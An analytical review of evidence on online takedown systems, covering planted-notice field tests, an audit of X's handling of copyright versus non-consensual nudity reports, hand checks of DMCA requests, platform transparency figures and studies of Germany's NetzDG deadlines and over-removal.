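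One of the notices asked a search engine to remove links to three websites for promoting gambling. It named only the sites' home pages, and didn't say which of the more than 2,000 indexed pages on each site were unlawful. The company's lawyers replied after 120 hours, arguing that the rules didn't apply to search engines, but the company still removed every page of all three sites from its results. Those pages included chess and other games of skill with no prize money. One of the sites offered no gambling and only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.

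Fear of missing the deadline doesn't explain this well, since the reply came three and a half days late. Dara gives the date of the reply but not of the removal, so the links may have come down earlier. The company seems to have distrusted its own legal argument and had little reason to defend the three websites. Dara concludes more generally that a short deadline and too few facts together lead services to comply mechanically. That may be right, but every notice in the study came under the same 36-hour rule, so the study can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of vague rules and the threat of liability.

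Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, tested the algorithms that platforms use to enforce copyright. According to the conference report *tilting perspectives 2017 first part* (2017), they uploaded both infringing and lawful material to platforms in Israel, including a video that copied protected work but qualified as fair use. Using both kinds of material makes it possible to detect under-removal as well as over-removal, which the Dutch test could not do. Fiala and Husovec list this study with those of Nas and Dara as evidence that services comply too readily with false notices.

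These tests are now mainly of historical interest. In the Dutch test, employees handled complaints by e-mail, whereas a large platform today would process most of the same complaints with software. The tests show that a complaint from a free e-mail account was once enough to get a lawful page removed, but not how often this would work now. The results may also reflect what researchers chose to test. According to a list of over-removal studies published at Stanford, many of the researchers had a particular interest in protecting free expression. The list's compiler, who once handled removals at Google, hopes for more data from people harmed by unlawful material.

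### The audit of X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also examined failures to remove content. They used an AI model to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with face-recognition and image-search services that the faces matched no real person. They posted each picture ten times on X, formerly Twitter, using ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright infringement under the DMCA and the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

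X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the other group, X removed none of the pictures in three weeks, took no action against the accounts, and never responded to the reports.

The copyright removals were probably fast because of liability rather than a fixed deadline, since the DMCA sets no number of hours. X risked losing its safe harbour if it ignored a copyright notice, but no federal law at the time required it to act on the nudity reports. Leaving those pictures up violated X's own policy but no duty to remove them, so it was not under-removal in the legal sense. Qiwei Li, the lead author, concludes in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies".

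The 25 reports in each group were not independent. In the copyright group, X removed all copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, which suggests that one employee or program handled them together. The copyright result is therefore closer to five decisions than to 25. X's silence on the nudity reports could even have a single cause, such as a queue that nobody was reading. If those reports also amounted to only five independent trials, the result would be compatible with a true removal rate as high as 45%, compared with about 11% if all 25 were independent.

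Even so, the contrast between the groups is too sharp to be due to chance. If X had treated the two kinds of report alike, and each woman's pictures counted as one case in each group, the probability that all five removals would be in the copyright group would be 1 in 252.

It is harder to say which difference between the groups mattered, because they differed in more than their legal force:

- **The form.** X's nudity form asked for official identification, which a fictional woman doesn't have. X may have treated those reports as incomplete, though it never said so.
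- **The message.** In a trial run, X asked for more information after a short copyright message, so the researchers wrote a longer one with the full legal statements. The nudity reports carried only three short sentences.
- **The date.** The researchers sent the copyright reports a week after the others, so a change at X during that week could have affected one group only.
- **The routine.** X was receiving more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and must have had an established way of handling them.

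The last of these may result from liability, since a company builds a fast process for the claims that can cost it money. The identification requirement is the more serious problem for the comparison, because a report that fails a validity check might not lead to removal under any legal regime. The audit also covered only one platform and one type of picture, of topless young white women, in posts that averaged about eight views. X might have acted sooner on pictures that were spreading widely, although it removed the posts in the copyright group within about a day, and those had no larger audience.

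The copyright notices were also untrue, because each claimed copyright for a woman who doesn't exist and gave a street address the researchers had generated at random. X accepted all of them, as section 512 allows when a notice is formally complete. The 25 removals are evidence that both a person depicted in such a picture and an impostor could get it removed quickly through copyright law. Li and colleagues discuss the ethics of using the DMCA in this way, and argue that an audit must sometimes break a platform's rules.

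In earlier trials, they had also found that a successful report did not remove other copies of the same picture, even those posted by the same account. Someone using the copyright route would therefore have had to find and report each copy separately. Copyright also usually belongs to whoever took the picture, not to the person in it.

### Has anyone varied the time limit?

These field tests can't be used to isolate the effect of legal deadlines on over-removal, because none of them sent the same notice to similar services under two different deadlines. Seven of ten Dutch hosts over-removed without a fixed limit, and six of seven Indian services did so with a limit of 36 hours. The countries, companies, legal claims and decades also differed, and samples of ten and seven are far too small to correct for those differences.

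In a side survey to check how difficult their mazes were, Fiala and Husovec randomly assigned 48 students either 15 or 30 seconds per maze. The students with 30 seconds gave significantly more correct answers, although the researchers describe the advantage as modest.

This shows that a shorter limit can cause more mistakes, but not that it causes more removals. The survey had no provider, no creator and no heavier penalty for a wrong "no". Students could also answer "I do not know", an option that a service facing a deadline doesn't have. A direct test would combine the survey with the game, giving some providers 15 seconds and others a minute, with the same one-sided penalties for all.

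Repeating the audit on X today might come close to a field version of these tests, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour limit has since taken effect. Both kinds of report would carry legal force, but only one would have a fixed deadline in hours. The comparison would still be imperfect because the penalties differ too. The audit would also need to include lawful pictures, since Hindi reports that Li worries the new law might lead to the removal of material beyond the images it targets.

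## How often are copyright removal requests mistaken?

To find out how often ordinary notices are wrong, someone has to check a sample of real notices by hand. Planted notices can't show this because they are wrong by design.

Copyright requests provide by far the most material to check. Ibosiola, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, collected a year of complaints from Lumen, a public archive of removal requests sent to Google, Twitter and other companies. The complaints from 2017 covered 1.05 billion web addresses, and 98.6% of the complaints were DMCA notices.

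### From letters to programs

A single notice can list thousands of web addresses, and each address is a separate removal request. Google received 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008. In 2012 it received more than 54 million, in 441,370 notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) takes these counts from Seng's *The State of the Discordant Union* (2014) and describes what happened between the two periods.

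Film and music companies began to use programs that crawl the web for titles or artists' names and then generate notices. Many hired specialist firms to do this. The services that received the most notices responded with their own programs, which process most requests without anyone looking at the material. As sending and processing notices became cheaper, the number of notices kept growing.

The main senders also changed, from copyright owners to agents. Urban and Quilter's *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006) found that copyright owners or their lawyers sent 98.5% of the notices Google received between March 2002 and August 2005. By 2013, according to Urban and colleagues, owners sent only 7.5% of requests and agents sent 91.8%.

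Google's public copyright report has no data after early May 2026, but the company still updates the raw data behind it. Van der Sar uses that raw data in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* to count 5.25 billion reported addresses between 1 January and 28 November 2026, a monthly rate roughly 27 times that of 2013. At one minute per address, Google would need about 33,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

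Programs send and receive most removal requests, but most services, unlike Google, still rely on people to review the ones they get. Of the 29 services that Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed, nine had received fewer than 100 notices in 2013, and a majority of the 29 still had people read the notices. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received 21 requests and rejected 76% of them.

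### Checking 1,826 requests by hand

The interviews with services and six large senders were the first of three studies by Urban and colleagues. The other two examined the requests themselves. Google paid for part of the work, but no funder saw the results before publication.

For the second study, the researchers drew 1,826 requests at random from 108.3 million that Lumen had received between May and October 2013. Almost all of the 108.3 million concerned Google's web search. Law students at Berkeley, following a detailed handbook, compared the copyrighted work in each request with the page the sender wanted removed, and recorded anything that looked wrong. The researchers spot-checked the students' work and concluded that 28.4% of requests raised at least one question about their validity.

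The clearest errors were requests that named one work and pointed to another, which made up 4.2% of the sample. A request about the television series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*. One about the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher* pointed to page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent". In the full archive, 4.2% would come to about 4.5 million requests in six months. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but their margin of error is the one for shares near 50%. For a share this small, the usual formula gives about 3.6 to 5.5 million. (Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 28.4% already includes these requests. If it doesn't, the total could be as high as 32.6%.)

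A larger group, 15.4%, had possible formal defects. Usually the sender had not properly identified the material (10.6%) or the copyrighted work (4.6%). A typical address in these requests led to a page of search results that listed many works. Such a request may not meet the DMCA's requirements but still concern pirated material. More than two-thirds of the sampled requests targeted torrent or file-search sites, which people often use to find pirated copies. Removing a vaguely identified page on one of those sites would often remove the material the sender meant, along with any lawful material on the same page.

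Requests almost always included signatures, contact details and sworn statements because Google's web form requires them, but the form did not help with identification. Urban and Quilter had found significant statutory flaws in one notice in 11, and in 2013 the comparable figure was closer to one request in six. An agent that checks only whether the form is complete would therefore miss most of the formal defects that matter.

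Another 7.3% of requests targeted material with a possible fair use defence. The students flagged remixes, cover versions, short extracts and material that seemed to be for teaching. They didn't have enough information for a full legal analysis, and some of this material was probably infringing. Some requests (2.3%) appeared to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

The 28.4% describes requests rather than Google's decisions, so it is not a rate of over-removal. It also counts requests that target the wrong film together with requests that target the right film but give a vague address.

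This estimate probably understates the share of flawed requests. In 26% of cases, the students could not record details of the material because the page or site was no longer live. Urban and colleagues then assumed that the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If all the wrong-work errors came from the other 74%, the error rate among those requests was about 5.7%, not 4.2%. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some rejected requests from Lumen.

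### Why image search has two error rates

Requests about web search so outnumber all others that a random sample contains almost nothing else. Urban and colleagues therefore applied the same checks to a separate sample of 1,732 requests about Google Image Search from the same six months. They found that 70.2% raised serious questions. They also give a figure of 36.8%.

The difference comes from one woman, given the pseudonym Ella Miller, who sent 52.9% of the sampled requests, or about 916. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of herself, and most of her requests targeted written comments that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. None of her requests appeared to be a copyright complaint. Of the remaining 816 or so requests, 36.8% were questionable. Including all of Miller's requests as questionable raises the share to 70.2% of the whole sample.

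The higher figure better reflects what Google received, while the lower one better reflects how other senders behaved. The lower figure is still uncertain because the 1,732 requests came from only 607 notices, and a few other busy senders could have changed it substantially.

It is hard to say whether Miller's requests were mistakes or false reports, since that depends on what she believed. She may have thought a copyright form was the right place to complain about harassment, or she may have known it wasn't and used it because copyright complaints get results, as they did in the audit of X.

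| | Web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 1,826 | about 816 |
| Sent by the copyright owner | 7.5% | 88.1% |
| Questionable for any reason | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Material not clearly identified | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Apparently not about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |

Karaganis has remarked that human senders made mistakes more often than machines, but that automation made human review impractical. The table fits the first point, as does the experience of several services, which told Urban and colleagues that the most reliable sign of a bad notice was a first-time or low-volume sender.

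But the people and the programs dealt with different material. Automated requests mostly targeted sites that specialise in finding or sharing files, where a request is likely to identify something infringing. Individuals and small businesses more often complained about blogs, social media and personal websites, where context matters more. A program might have made more mistakes than they did with the same material.

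The second half of the remark matters more for the total number of errors. Apart from Miller's, the image-search requests in the archive would include only about 6,000 questionable ones, compared with about 30 million among the mostly automated web-search requests. A sender with a lower error rate can still make far more errors, and nobody has time to find them.

Some of these errors were easy to prevent. Urban and colleagues found that one firm, MarkMonitor, had sent 57,555 requests during the six months in 2013 aimed at four file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012. Most other large senders had stopped targeting those sites. Checking whether a site still exists takes no legal judgement, but a sender that loses nothing by sending a useless request has little reason to check.

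### Figures for 2025 and 2026

The companies' current reports mainly give the outcomes of requests, which are easy to mistake for error rates. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that senders asked Google to remove more than five billion web addresses from its search results in 2025. Google removed about 54% of them. Another 35% were not in its index, 8% were duplicates, and Google took no action on 3%.

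The 35% are not necessarily errors. Google accepts requests for pages it has not yet indexed and blocks those pages in advance, which helps against pirate sites that keep moving to new addresses. Van der Sar found that by November 2026 such pages made up 54% of all reported addresses, largely because of requests from Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Google presumably has no stored copy of these pages to compare with the claim, so it has to rely more on the sender.

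The 3%, roughly 150 million addresses, is the closest figure to an error rate, but it includes only the problems Google noticed. According to TorrentFreak, Google is good at catching mistaken requests aimed at established sites such as Wikipedia or *The New York Times*. It is more likely to miss a mistaken request about an obscure blog.

Acceptance rates are just as hard to compare between companies. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* shows that its search engine, Bing, accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million addresses reported in the first half of 2026. That total excludes requests Microsoft rejected in a preliminary review. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* shows that the company acted on about 44% of 124,872 copyright reports about material it hosted in the first half of 2025, up from 12% of 11,508 in the previous six months. Cloudflare commonly took no action because a report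 was incomplete or invalid, or because it had already dealt with the material. The gap between 99.71% and 44% may be due as much to what each company counts as to the quality of the requests.

A few senders also dominate any average taken over web addresses. Link-Busters, which works for large book publishers, sent 3.2 billion of the five billion addresses reported to Google in 2025. TorrentFreak considers it fairly accurate because it concentrates on a small set of sites, mostly ones offering pirated books. If so, the overall error rate for addresses reported to Google could look low even if thousands of small senders made mistakes constantly. Ibosiola and colleagues found that in 2017 the most active 10% of senders reported more than a billion addresses, while the other 90% reported only 550,000.

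AI has made it easier to send bad requests. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes many AI-generated notices from the company Enforcity about content that did not exist on Automattic's services, which include WordPress.com. Automattic had to process 838 unusable reports from Enforcity in the second half of 2025. It suspects that Enforcity's clients pay for each report, whether or not it is justified. A compliance agent could reject many such notices by checking whether the page exists.

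Software can also improve requests. Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Binge, Bot, Repeat*, built a program that finds Telegram channels sharing pirated films. Each report it produces includes evidence and an explanation of what the channel does. Over 61 days, the reports led to the removal of 524 channels and 71 bots. Stakeholders the researchers consulted said the added context made reports easier to sort, though the number of removals doesn't show how much that context helped. The approach does address the most common defect in the 2013 web-search sample, where senders often failed to identify the material.

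### What YouTube's disputes reveal

Error rates differ sharply among YouTube's copyright tools. Anyone can request a removal through a web form, but only a few thousand approved companies can use Content ID, which automatically compares uploads with files that copyright owners supply. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of web-form requests in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for the other tools.

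The 6% figure excludes honest mistakes, so the total share of bad web-form requests must be higher. In the first half of 2021, YouTube classed 8.6% of web-form requests as abusive and another 6.5% as invalid, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of Content ID claims in 2025 but won 67% of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. The true share of wrong claims could be much higher, because most uploaders never dispute a claim. But the 67% can't be applied to all claims, since uploaders with a good case are more likely to object. In more than 90% of claims, the copyright owner chose to leave the video up and take the advertising revenue.

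A removal may also lead people to post less afterwards. In one study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts, users posted 3.2% less after a takedown. The effect on each account is small, but it could be large in total across millions of removals. Some of the missing posts may have been infringing, so the whole decline can't be counted as a loss of lawful speech.

### Liability and volume without a clock

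The DMCA sets no fixed deadline, so its record can't be used to compare services that have a deadline with services that don't. Services mainly cited liability when they told Urban and colleagues why they removed doubtful material, and one described rejecting a doubtful notice as "betting the company". A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while the sender of a fraudulent notice owes only the damage that someone can prove. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything they were asked to.

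A high volume of requests can act somewhat like a short deadline. If the number of requests doubles and the staff doesn't grow, each request gets half as much attention, much as it would if the time limit were halved. So the automation at Google and other large services is indirect evidence of what a short deadline might do elsewhere. But under the DMCA, an overloaded service can also delay difficult cases, and some do.

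One large service said that as many as 15 people might examine a difficult request. Another searched up to six times for material that a notice had described badly, and 7 to 8% of the requests it received concerned material that wasn't on its servers. A third contacted a company's international headquarters about fan works that a hired agent had targeted, and the company withdrew the notice. At one service, the hardest cases went to a biweekly meeting of senior staff, so many of them would have missed a 48-hour deadline whether the meeting was held twice a week or every two weeks.

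## What happened when Germany set a 24-hour limit?

Unlike the DMCA, NetzDG set fixed deadlines. They applied from January 2018 to networks with more than two million users in Germany. The networks' own figures didn't show the bulk deletion of lawful posts that critics had expected, and researchers still disagree about whether the figures could have shown it.

### House rules first, German law second

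Facebook, YouTube and Twitter checked a reported post against their own rules before they looked at German law. As Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, describes it, a reviewer who found a breach of the house rules removed the post and stopped there. A post that passed went on to a check against the criminal code only if the user had complained under NetzDG. (Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany’s NetzDG*, describe Twitter as an exception that applied German law directly.)

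The companies had practical reasons to apply their house rules before German law. A removal under house rules took the post down worldwide, while one under German law blocked it only in Germany. Applying house rules also took less legal skill, and Echikson and Knodt suggest that it shielded decisions from NetzDG's penalties.

The platforms' complaint forms differed much more than their review processes. YouTube and Twitter put a NetzDG option in the menu beside each post. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) reports that Twitter users then had to pick the relevant paragraph of the criminal code and acknowledge that a wrongful report broke Twitter's rules. Facebook put its form on a separate page, linked from its legal information, and warned users that a false statement could be punishable by law. In the first half of 2018, Facebook received 886 complaints, covering 1,704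 posts, while YouTube and Twitter each received more than 200,000.

The removal counts below come from *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government's answer to questions from the opposition FDP. The times come from Echikson and Knodt. The last column divides each company's reports by the number of staff it assigned to them.

| January to June 2018 | Reported | Removed | Removal rate | Removals made within 24 hours | Reports per reviewer per month |
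|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% | 76.4% | about 4 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% | 93.0% | about 360 |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% | 93.8% | about 880 |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 332 | 26.4% | 92.7% | about 50 |

Twitter's reviewers had by far the least time for each report, and they removed the smallest share of reported content. This is weak evidence that hurry alone does not lead to removal, because the four companies received different material and had different attitudes to free speech.

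The deadline also affected people outside Germany. Change.org, a petition site, told Echikson and Knodt that its international team prioritized German complaints, sometimes at the expense of complaints from other countries.

YouTube's removal rate stayed between 22% and 27% until the end of 2020. Twitter's rose from 9% in late 2018 to 16% a year later, as the number of complaints more than tripled.

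In 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook for incomplete reporting, because its low published totals left out complaints that users had sent through the ordinary reporting menu. Griffin, in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, reports a second fine, for a design that steered users towards that menu and away from the NetzDG form. Andres and Slivko mention only one fine and give a sum of €5 million. Neither fine was for leaving an unlawful post online. Facebook's NetzDG complaints rose from 674 in the first half of 2019 to 3,087 in the second, possibly because of the fines.

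### What a removal rate can show

Echikson and Knodt concluded from the first reports that the law had not forced platforms to "take down, ask later". The figures rule out the crudest prediction, that networks would delete whatever anyone reported, but platforms may still have over-removed content on a large scale.

Suppose users report 1,000 videos and YouTube removes 271 of them, its rate in early 2018. If 100 of the 1,000 were unlawful, YouTube took down at least 171 lawful videos even though it rejected almost three-quarters of the complaints. If 500 were unlawful, it left at least 229 of them online. Readers can't tell from the published reports which case is closer to the truth, because no independent reviewer checked a sample of the decisions against German law.

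*An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) quotes Google's view that most NetzDG complaints were "unsubstantiated", though Google was judging complaints it had itself rejected. If Google is right, the first case is more realistic, and a rate of 27% might be too high.

Removal rates are more informative when someone has first judged whether the material is illegal. In early 2017, before the law, the youth-protection body Jugendschutz.net reported 200 posts it considered illegal on each of three platforms. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister used these results to argue for NetzDG. Later that year, two German organisations reported a little over 200 items in a similar exercise for the European Commission, and the platforms removed them all. The 24-hour duty did not yet apply, although parliament may already have passed the law.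 But Griffin cites a 2020 investigation by the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, which found that platforms, especially YouTube, still often failed to remove manifestly illegal posts after a complaint.

All of these tests measured failures to remove unlawful posts. To detect wrongful removals, testers would also have had to report lawful posts, as researchers did with copyright.

### Blocked satire and abusive complaints

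The best-known wrongful removal happened in the law's first days, when Twitter suspended the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* after it mocked a post by Beatrix von Storch, a politician of the far-right AfD. Twitter and Facebook had taken down her post, which accused the Cologne police of appeasing "barbaric, gang-raping Muslim hordes of men".

According to Echikson and Knodt, Twitter blocked von Storch's post under German law but suspended *Titanic* under its own rules. Many critics of NetzDG still treated the suspension as proof that they were right. The new law may have made Twitter's staff more cautious, but they could have made the same mistake without it. A reviewer or filter that looks only at the words of a parody can easily mistake it for the original.

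As of November 2018, Echikson and Knodt knew of no further press reports of doubtful removals. Heldt mentions several cases involving satire and innocent pictures, and says the platforms never disclosed why they removed them. Griffin cites two press reports from 2020 of false NetzDG complaints that led to blocking. These cases show that people could abuse the system successfully, but there are far too few to estimate how often they did.

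The procedure made abuse hard to notice. Tworek and Leerssen point out that the three big platforms told uploaders about a complaint only after deciding to remove the post. In the first half of 2018, Google asked complainants for more information 2,380 times but contacted no uploaders. A reviewer who hears only from the complainant is unlikely to learn that a quotation is accurate or that two people are in a private feud.

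Facebook's warning about false statements may have discouraged some abusive complaints, but Heldt worries that it also deterred honest users who weren't sure what counts as a crime. Facebook received few complaints, but its form was also hard to find, so we can't tell how much of a difference the warning made.

### Two evaluations that disagree

The German justice ministry commissioned an evaluation from the law professor Martin Eifert, who delivered it in 2020. According to Griffin, Eifert analysed the platforms' reports and surveyed the platforms, the Federal Office of Justice, legal experts and civil-society groups, mostly associations of lawyers. He concluded that the law had largely achieved its aims.

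Griffin objects that Eifert treated compliance as success. The evaluation showed that networks had set up better complaint procedures, but not whether these reduced hate speech.

Eifert wrote that fears of NetzDG causing systematic over-removal would remain "mere speculation" until someone comprehensively evaluated the content of the decisions. The government then said that it saw no signs of over-removal. This went further than Eifert did, because nobody had carried out that evaluation.

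Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, reached a different conclusion. They used five indirect tests:

- how many removals the platforms made under house rules and how many under NetzDG;
- how quickly the platforms removed posts;
- whether the authorities had fined anyone for failing to remove posts;
- whether the law's safeguards against over-removal worked in practice;
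- what the platforms themselves thought.

*Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* found signs of over-removal. It also found that NetzDG probably had no direct, significant regulatory effect, because platforms removed little content solely under the law compared with what they removed, often automatically, under their own rules. No public or private body commissioned the study, so its independence from the government is one point in its favour.

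Its two findings would conflict if the law had barely changed what platforms removed, because it then couldn't have caused much over-removal. But Liesching and colleagues also suggest that over-removal had become part of the house rules, which platforms had written broadly enough to cover the German offences. In that case, the law could have had a large effect even though platforms didn't cite it as the reason for many removals.

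The results of each test could also have an innocent explanation. Fast removals could mean that reviewers deleted doubtful posts without thinking, or that most of the posts they removed were obviously unlawful. If the authorities never fined a network for keeping a post up, the networks may have been deleting too much, or the authorities may have been lenient. Griffin notes that Eifert and Liesching both relied on the same basic pattern, in which platforms settled most complaints within 24 hours and removed about a quarter of the reported material. Eifert took this as evidence against over-removal, while Liesching took it as evidence of over-removal.

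### Did German tweets become less hateful?

Andres and Slivko measured what people wrote on Twitter instead of what Twitter removed. They randomly sampled followers of two right-wing populist parties, Germany's AfD and Austria's FPÖ, and kept the 1,337 users whose location they could establish. NetzDG applied to the 602 in Germany but not to the other 735, most of whom lived in Austria. They collected these users' original tweets from July 2016 to June 2019 and picked out about 160,000 that mentioned migration or religion.

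Google's Perspective tool scored each tweet from 0 to 1 on measures such as insults and attacks on someone's identity. Andres and Slivko compared the change in German scores after January 2018 with the change elsewhere. On most measures, German scores fell by about 0.02 relative to the others. They fell by 0.03 for identity attacks, where the average score was 0.57. Andres and Slivko found no significant effect on threats. In a smaller group of regular posters, they estimate that the average German user sent about one fewer identity attack a month, out of about nine, but this estimate is less certain.

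The average score for identity attacks fell from 0.60 to 0.57 in Germany but rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the comparison group, so part of the effect comes from a change outside Germany. The result depends on the assumption that German users would have followed a similar path without the law. This assumption is reasonable because the two groups had followed similar trends before 2018. The effect also disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had started a year earlier.

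Andres and Slivko acknowledge that their study can't test for over-removal. They downloaded the tweets in May 2020, so anything Twitter had deleted by then was missing. The drop could have come from deletions, users toning down their language, or users leaving. They think toning down mattered most, because the change was mainly among moderately hateful tweets rather than the most hateful ones.

They nevertheless suggest that Twitter moderated carefully, since the effect appeared only in tweets about migration and religion. But this pattern seems equally consistent with over-removal, because lawful but offensive tweets about migration are what an overcautious platform would delete by mistake. A high Perspective score doesn't make a tweet illegal, so some of the decline may well have been in lawful speech, whether or not Twitter deleted any of it.

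NetzDG introduced its 24-hour deadline, complaint forms, reporting duties and fines together, so even a perfect estimate of the law's effect on tweets would not isolate the effect of the deadline.

Griffin interviewed seven people from organisations that campaign against online hate, and they thought NetzDG had done little to reduce it. This is compatible with the Twitter results, because hardly anyone would notice a change of 0.02 in an average score. Small changes online might still matter offline. Griffin cites Müller and Schwarz (2018), who linked access to Facebook with violence against refugees in German towns, though their finding doesn't show whether attacks fell after the law took effect.

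### Were the deleted comments lawful?

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) found that 99.7% of deleted comments on large German Facebook pages and 98.9% of those on large German YouTube channels were lawful.

The researchers chose ten Facebook pages and ten YouTube channels in each of Germany, France and Sweden, all belonging to major media outlets, politicians or parties. For two weeks in each country in the summer of 2023, a program recorded the comments under recent posts every eight or ten minutes to track which ones disappeared. Of almost 1.28 million comments, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then assessed random samples of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in Germany and France, and all the deleted comments in Sweden.

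The last column below multiplies the deletion rate by the lawful share.

| | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | about 6 |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | about 11 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | about 4 |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | about 113 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | about 63 |
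| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | about 39 |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG may explain the German figures, because platforms could be deleting lawful comments to avoid fines. Its director, Mchangama, makes the same argument in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (2024), but he also allows for other causes, including broader hate-speech policies, media pressure and companies' concern for their reputations.

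The data do not support the inference well. The study couldn't tell whether a comment was deleted by the platform, by the user who wrote it, or by newspaper staff tidying up the paper's own page. Some deletions may therefore have had nothing to do with NetzDG, such as when a user deleted a comment because of a typing error.

The group points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, found about 89% to 95% of the material it acted on before any user reported it. Because that figure covers only material Meta acted on, it doesn't measure how many of the vanished comments Meta deleted, as opposed to page owners or the commenters themselves.

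The comparison between countries doesn't help much either. On YouTube, lawful comments disappeared most often in Germany, as the argument predicts, but on Facebook they disappeared about half as often in Germany as in France, which had no such law. NetzDG applied to both platforms in Germany, so something else must explain at least part of the pattern. The researchers warn that the pages differed between countries, and that riots in France during the study may have led to more illegal comments there.

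Most deleted comments were also lawful in a study from Denmark, where NetzDG didn't apply. The earlier study, by some of the same organisations, found that 98.9% of the comments deleted from five media pages on Facebook were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube.

Platforms often delete lawful material for their own reasons. Almost 30% of the deleted comments on Swedish Facebook pages were spam. Removing spam is literally over-removal, since no law requires it, but few people would object. The study's category of "general expressions of opinion" is more worrying. It made up between 56% and 83% of deleted comments, depending on the sample. These comments contained no illegal content, hate speech or personal attacks, and the study could not establish why they were deleted.

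The method may also have missed many removals that NetzDG caused. If a filter deleted a comment within a few minutes, the program might never have recorded it. The program also followed posts for only 48 hours, so it would have missed most removals that used the seven-day limit.

The study is good evidence that most deleted comments on these pages were lawful, but poor evidence that a 24-hour limit was the reason they were deleted. The group's position hasn't changed much. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, Alkiviadou (2025), another of its researchers, argues that NetzDG and the EU's Digital Services Act both put free expression at risk by leaving decisions about what to remove to platforms.

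### Why the figures showed no mass deletion

Limiting fines to systematic failure probably did the most to prevent mass deletion, because it kept C_k small. Griffin adds that the law required networks to check whether reported content was unlawful, so deleting everything unread would arguably have broken it too.

German courts also gave uploaders some protection. In August 2018 an appeal court in Dresden held that Facebook could delete hate speech that was legal in Germany, but later that month a Munich appeal court held that it could not delete legal posts. While the law was unclear, a network that wrongly removed a post could be sued and might lose. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Facebook's terms were invalid where they did not fairly balance the company's interests against users' rights, including free expression.

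The main weakness of this explanation is that in January 2018 the networks couldn't know how strictly the authorities would apply the law, which allowed fines of up to €50 million. One might therefore expect them to have deleted more at first and relaxed later. YouTube's removal rate was highest in the first half-year, but only by a few percentage points, and Twitter's rate later rose.

The seven-day limit for harder cases seems to have mattered less. YouTube and Twitter made about 93% of their removals within a day, so they rarely used the extra time before removing a post. Facebook, which had only a handful of complaints per reviewer, used it more often. It consulted outside lawyers 54 times in the first half of 2018, while Google did so 40 times and Twitter 107 times, though each of those two received more than 200,000 complaints. The longer limit may still have helped with posts that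 stayed online, because reviewers who were unsure after 24 hours had not yet missed a deadline. The networks' reports can't confirm this, because the law required them to publish decision times only for complaints that led to removal.

If mass deletion did occur, the reports might not have shown it, because platforms also removed reported content under their own house rules. In the first half of 2018, YouTube attributed 27.7% of its removals after NetzDG complaints to the German law. By the second half of 2020, the share was 2.5%. Removals under NetzDG fell from 16,176 to 1,865, while those under house rules rose from 42,121 to 71,612. YouTube may have broadened its rules until they covered nearly everything that German law prohibited, or users may have started to report different material.

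The reports covered only NetzDG complaints. They left out posts that a platform removed after an ordinary complaint or that its own software found, which were far more numerous. According to Echikson and Knodt, Facebook blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred in the first half of 2018 and removed six million worldwide under its own hate-speech rules. If fear of German fines made Facebook apply those rules more strictly, the extra removals would be counted in the six million, along with posts that had nothing to do with Germany.

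## How are false reports used as a weapon?

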